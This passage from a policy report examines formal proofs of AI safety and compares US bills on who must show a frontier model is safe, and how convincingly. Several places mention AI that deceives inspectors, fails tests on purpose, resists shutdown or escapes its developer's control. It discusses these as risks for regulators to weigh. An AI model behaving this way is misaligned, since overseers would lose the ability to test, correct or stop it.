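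But the transformers had only one layer, and any programmer could do their task in one line of code. Gross and colleagues also found a serious obstacle to applying the method to larger models. A trained network contains small irregularities that don't follow any pattern researchers can explain. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which these irregularities add up, even if they mostly cancel out in practice. With many layers, these allowances can grow until the proof guarantees almost nothing. The method might still work for models that developers train to be easy to explain, but it is still far from providing a proof about a general AI agent.

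### Proofs about the physical world

Andrew Dickson, a critic of using formal verification against major AI threats, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Before NASA landed a rover on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but this didn't prove that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

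Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are harder to model than a Mars landing, because they involve human bodies and minds. To prove that a new virus is harmless, scientists would need to simulate how it affects a person over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion more complicated ones. Scientists would also need detailed measurements of the body to start the simulation. He doubts that AI will solve these problems in time, since human experts haven't solved them in millions of hours of work.

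Omohundro replied that the DNA synthesiser would only check an approved list, and that he and Tegmark never proposed to simulate bodies. He also pointed out that engineers build safe bridges by following tested design rules, without simulating every atom, and that a proof could show that a design follows those rules.

The first reply works well for the synthesiser, but it leaves the hard question to the board that approves the list. The second is weaker, since bridge rules work partly because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse might be able to make that happen without breaking any rule. An advanced AI system that worked against its users would be that kind of designer, and Tegmark and Omohundro insist that proofs must hold up against such a system.

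Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a machine matches the one described in the proof, since it could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden circuit. A person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspections.

Omohundro accepts that hardware is a problem and gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring ones. The attacker can break a property that engineers proved about the software, because the proof assumed that memory keeps its contents. Omohundro would extend the proof's model of the hardware to include these electrical effects and rewrite programs so that they never use memory in the harmful way. This could stop Rowhammer, but an attack that relies on a different physical effect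 would require extending the model again.

Tegmark and Omohundro also propose chips with sensors that detect tampering and erase their secret keys. In a talk on secure AI hardware, David Dalrymple, known as davidad, similarly distinguished between software and hardware. He considers it possible to create software without exploitable bugs, but attackers can still interfere with the supply chain or, if they get close enough to a chip, use electromagnetic signals. A law that relied on provable hardware would therefore also need inspectors in chip factories and data centres.

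### A ban or a formality

Critics of putting the burden of proof on developers argue that nobody can prove a general AI system safe, so the rule would amount to a ban. They also argue that companies would satisfy it by proving something trivial, such as that a chatbot never prints a particular word. Either objection could be right, depending on how the authorities write the specifications.

"Ban" is an accurate description of Tier 3 today, though the proposal's supporters wouldn't necessarily see this as a problem. The Future of Life Institute argues that specialised tools can provide almost all the benefits people expect from general AI, including better cancer diagnosis and fewer road deaths. Aguirre admits that cures for some diseases would arrive later and calls this a real drawback. He thinks the delay is worth accepting because humanity can build general AI later if it waits but may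 not recover from building it too early. People who disagree with him about that risk will reject Tier 3 even if they like formal methods.

The institute defends the proposal mainly by arguing that other industries already have to demonstrate safety. It says that an American nuclear plant needs an approved study that puts the annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million, that drug companies have to show that side effects stay below an acceptable level, and that even sandwich sellers have to meet safety standards.

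The comparisons with nuclear power, drugs and aviation are good arguments for making companies provide the evidence, but they support Tiers 1 and 2 better than Tier 3, because none of these industries has to supply a formal proof. Nuclear engineers estimate risks from models and past failures, and drug trials can miss rare side effects. Aviation authorities accept formal proofs about flight software but don't require them.

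The institute's better argument for Tier 3 is that general AI could deceive people and make long-term plans. Unlike a reactor, an AI system might behave differently when it is being inspected, which makes test results less reliable. This is a strong reason to want evidence other than tests, but it doesn't make a proof possible. A government that accepted the argument would still be prohibiting these systems for an unknown length of time.

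Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about the risk of trivial proofs in *Verified but Vacuous*. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method of generating verified code. On a standard set of programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of those had a proof tied to a separate specification of what the program should do. About 95% had no stated requirement for the program's result, though the verifier still checked other properties, such as that the program finishes. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report such results, not the method, which did not instruct the model to state a requirement. They also caution that a proof can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification.

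They give an example of a specification that is too weak. A program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result isn't negative. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. In their own system, every proof had to refer to a separate specification, yet 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests. These were short programs with clear purposes, and a specification for "controllability" would be much easier to get wrong. A company under commercial pressure would also have a reason to choose a weak one.

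An authority could reduce this risk by writing the specifications itself and publishing them before any company applies. It could then pay for people and AI agents to look for a harmful system that satisfies them. Ye and colleagues did something similar in their software projects, where they let agents prove that a specification was impossible to meet, which exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. The search could be fairly thorough for a specification like "the chip stops within an hour of its last token", but for "the system never resists being turned off", the authority would first have to decide what counts as resistance.

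## Frontier AI bills and the standard of proof they set

Legislators have so far asked AI developers for much less than the formal proof that the Future of Life Institute wants. Their bills differ in the burden and standard of proof they set. The burden determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard is how convincing the evidence has to be. In an ordinary American lawsuit, the person suing has the burden, and the standard is that the claim is more likely true than not.

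### California's three standards

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, had three successive standards of proof in about six months. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or likely to perform as well as those.

An early text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, required a developer to work out whether it could make a "positive safety determination" before it started training a model. It could do so only if it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer that couldn't rule this out could still train the model but had to take a list of precautions. Because the developer couldn't test the model before training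 it, it would have had to predict the model's abilities, probably from those of smaller models.

The second standard was "reasonable assurance", a phrase auditors use for a high but not absolute level of confidence. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also proposed removing the exemption for models that a developer had judged safe in advance, and adding outside audits from 2028.

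The text of California's AI safety bill stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", but opponents said that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech called this "virtually impossible". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* agrees, since it is hard to discover everything a large language model can do, but points out that the bill didn't require such proof. It adds that the misreading probably helped to get the standard removed. The researchers were right that there was a scientific problem, because nobody had agreed on which tests would justify even a high level of confidence.

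In August 2024, SB 1047's supporters replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" in the bill. Their *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that models can behave in unexpected ways and that developers can't foresee every harm.

The change from assurance to reasonable care changed the level of confidence required and also shifted the standard's focus from the model to the developer's conduct. A company that runs every test a competent competitor would run, and gets inconclusive results, can't honestly give an assurance that the model is safe, but it may well have taken reasonable care. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, which defends the bill, stresses that nobody has to "prove" anything under this standard. A late version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* still prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

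Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the amended bill cautious support. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that he liked the requirement that companies adopt a safety plan and be honest about it, because some had no plan or a vague one. He also expected a clearer standard of care to deter harm.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to the law firm Foley (2024), his concerns were about which models the bill covered. The veto is therefore weak evidence that the standard of proof was too high, especially since the legislature had already lowered it.

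California's next law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. It took effect in January 2026, according to a summary of the lawyer Jonathan Tam's *United States*. The law requires a documented process, which is the most lenient option open to a regulator. A developer has to describe how it manages risk but doesn't have to show that a particular model is safe enough. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual compliance audits from 2028.

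### The federal proposals of 2026

Members of Congress have proposed going further. The table shows what each proposal would require and its status on 4 December 2026.

| Proposal | Who must show what | When | How convincingly | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | An outside evaluator tells the Commerce Department whether the largest developers control catastrophic risk well enough | At least every six months | Benefits must outweigh the risk, in the evaluator's professional judgment | Introduced, under revision |
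| Anthropic's draft | The government must show that a model is dangerous | Before blocking its release or use | A foreseeable and imminent risk of large harm | Shared privately with lawmakers |
| MONITOR Act | The developer must satisfy a new regulator, with independent organisations doing the evaluations | Before release | Well enough to get approval | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | The developer must meet federal safety standards, and government staff test the model | Before internal or outside use | As the government's standards require | Discussion draft |
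| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No evidence would make a superintelligent system legal | At any time | – | Introduced |

None of these bills appears to set a maximum probability of catastrophe or require a formal proof, judging by the July text of the FRONTIER Act and the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act comes closest to setting a numerical standard. It would let CAISI, a federal AI testing centre, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources they put into new models. These limits could be numerical, but they would cap the speed of development rather than the probability of harm.

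The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, as saying companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide use. That puts the burden of proof on developers, but "homework" could mean anything from a folder of test results to a quantitative guarantee. The sponsors released the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

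All of this could change soon. Bills that don't pass by early January lapse with the current Congress, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) finds no consensus on which ideas should become law, and President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

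### What the FRONTIER Act asks evaluators to judge

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with weapons, a cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. A thousand separate thefts of $2 million each wouldn't count, because no single theft reaches the threshold.

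Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator would judge whether the company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the likelihood and size of both.

This is a cost-benefit test, and it can permit a lot of risk. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of enabling a cyberattack that causes $500 billion in damage, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. If the evaluator expects $30 billion in benefits, the model passes on a simple reading of the test. A rule that capped the probability of such an attack at one in 10,000 would block the same model. The people who benefit may also be different from those harmed by the attack, and the definition doesn't account for this.

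Evaluators propose their own tests and methods when they apply for a licence, so an evaluator could in principle demand proofs for a narrow component, such as the code that shuts a model down. Evaluators can lose their licence if models they have approved turn out to be too risky, which gives them a reason to be strict. But the bill also makes them immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a traditional legal standard that is higher than the one used in most civil cases. The July text sets no equivalent standard for developers to show that a model is safe.

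Companies can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an evaluator for these assessments, give it access or file reports. If a model fails the cost-benefit test, these fines don't directly apply, and the Commerce Secretary would have to issue an emergency order to stop the model.

Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, is rewriting it. On 19 November she released a summary of the new version, which would let stricter state laws stand, but the full text had not been published ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Hashim and colleagues consider the revised version the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

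### Who loses when the tests are inconclusive

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act would cover a model that helped someone make nerve gas, but this draft apparently would not. Outside evaluators, whom the developers may pay, would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk.

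Under this draft, developers may release a model unless someone shows it is dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act reverses the burden of proof by barring developers from releasing an advanced model until the regulator approves it.

The difference matters most when the evidence is thin, as it usually is for a new model. Suppose evaluators ask a model for help with a biological weapon 3,000 times, in many different ways, and it never gives any. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that it would help in fewer than one in 1,000 similar attempts. If the regulator wants this rate to be below one in a million, the developer hasn't shown that the model meets the limit, which would take about three million attempts in which the model never helps. But the government hasn't shown an imminent danger either. On this evidence, Anthropic's draft would allow the release, and a licensing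 law with this limit would forbid it.

The word "imminent" makes the government's task harder still. Officials could have good evidence that a model would give terrorists new abilities, but struggle to show that the harm was about to happen if the terrorists would need a year to use them. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders also require an imminent risk, which it defines as "present or impending", but they can stop training and internal use as well as release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. According to Bot Mutiny, an Anthropic spokesperson had told Politico before that criticism appeared that the draft contains sensible policies the company has promoted since June.

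In late November, Amodei outlined stricter rules than those in the draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that these rules include risk assessments before training, government power to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further.

There is a case for each burden. In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted a warning from the International AI Safety Report, whose lead author is Yoshua Bengio. The report warned that measures based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary or useless, but that waiting for better evidence may leave governments too late to prevent the harm. Putting the burden on the government makes sense if mistakes are small and easy to correct, but less sense for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because no order can recall the copies.

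The burden of proof also determines what happens if the regulator is short of staff. If companies need prior approval, they all wait, but if the government has to show danger, models are released unexamined. A deadline for the regulator can turn the first kind of rule into the second. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a different proposal in which CAISI has to evaluate models before release but can't block them, and developers may release a model if CAISI doesn't finish in time, so the strength of the check depends on CAISI's ability to keep up.

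Requiring prior approval doesn't guarantee a high standard of proof, because a regulator could approve every model submitted with complete forms. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan for federal AI charters would require high-risk systems to demonstrate safety in isolated government test facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A requirement to "demonstrate safety" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the property, the tests and the acceptable failure rate.

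Some proposals avoid the problem by asking for something easier to show. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), would require developers to keep a way to suspend or shut down their systems. A company can demonstrate this in a drill, which is far easier than meeting the Future of Life Institute's demand for proof that a system will never resist shutdown. However, a successful drill doesn't show that the switch would work against a system that was trying to avoid being shut down.

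### Banning capabilities

A law can also ban AI systems for their capabilities, however carefully their developers behave. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently outlaw superintelligence. Their summary from early September, before they introduced the bill, defines this partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". The phrase needs more detail because AI systems already beat people at many intellectual tasks, and a court would have to decide how many tasks are enough.

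ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed a licensing system in *A Narrow Path* (2024). Its plan would ban superintelligence, AI systems that can break out of their environment, and AI systems that improve other AI systems. Other powerful systems would need a valid safety justification before deployment.

Under a simple ban, the government would normally have to prove in court that a system has the forbidden capability, and one successful demonstration might be enough. Under a licensing requirement, the developer has to show that the capability is absent, which no number of failed attempts can prove. Suppose evaluators give a model 500 chances to break out of a test environment and it fails every time. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is still 0.6%, and at that rate a customer who ran the model 1,000 times could expect about six escapes.

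Even this bound holds only for the way the evaluators used the model. A customer might write better instructions or connect it to better tools, and further training might bring out an ability the tests missed. The model might recognise the test and fail on purpose. Tests can still make it much more plausible that a capability is absent, especially if the model still does badly at easier versions of the task after evaluators retrain it.

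Proving that a model's environment is secure is more realistic than proving that the model itself is safe. Engineers could verify a small program that blocks all of a system's network connections, much as the seL4 team verified a kernel. The model's abilities would then matter less, as long as the hardware worked as assumed and nobody connected the system to something else. This proof would satisfy a law that banned escapes, but not ControlAI's plan, which bans systems capable of escaping.

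### Effects on developers

So far, the documented changes concern paperwork and timing, and there is no evidence among them that a developer has changed a model's architecture to meet a legal standard of proof. SB 53 requires large developers in California to publish a safety framework. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, but no law required this. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases, although AP describes the main agreement between Trump and the companies, signed in September, as voluntary.

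The effects in the next table are predictions, based on what each rule would reward.

| Standard | Capability | Release | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and report incidents | Little pressure to change | Goes ahead once the documents are ready | Revise the documents |
| Take reasonable care | Add the safeguards that competitors use | Run the usual tests first and keep records | Repeat the tests after large changes |
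| Release unless the government shows danger | Reduce the few dangers that the law names | Goes ahead when the company is ready | Update freely, and withdraw a version if ordered to |
| No release without approval | Favour abilities that are easy to test and limit | Later and less often | Save up small changes for one application |
| Ban named capabilities | Remove related skills, or build narrower systems | Hold back models close to the limit | Check each update for the banned capability |

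Requiring approval only for public release could lead a company to keep its strongest model in-house and use it to build the next one, while releasing a weaker version that was easier to approve. The SAFE AI Act would prevent this by requiring tests before internal use as well. Amodei has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one. That would allow at most about four to six such steps a year, even if training took no time.

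Rules about updates depend on how the law distinguishes a small change from a new model. The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report when a developer makes a "substantial modification", such as releasing a model's parameters or adding a feature that calls for a new risk assessment. An emergency order would normally also cover later versions made by retraining the same model, so a company couldn't escape it with a minor update.

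A developer might also try to avoid being covered by the FRONTIER Act, which applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The bill's July text lets officials raise this threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, companies will need less computing power to reach a given level of capability, so a model could be as dangerous as those the bill was written for and still be exempt.
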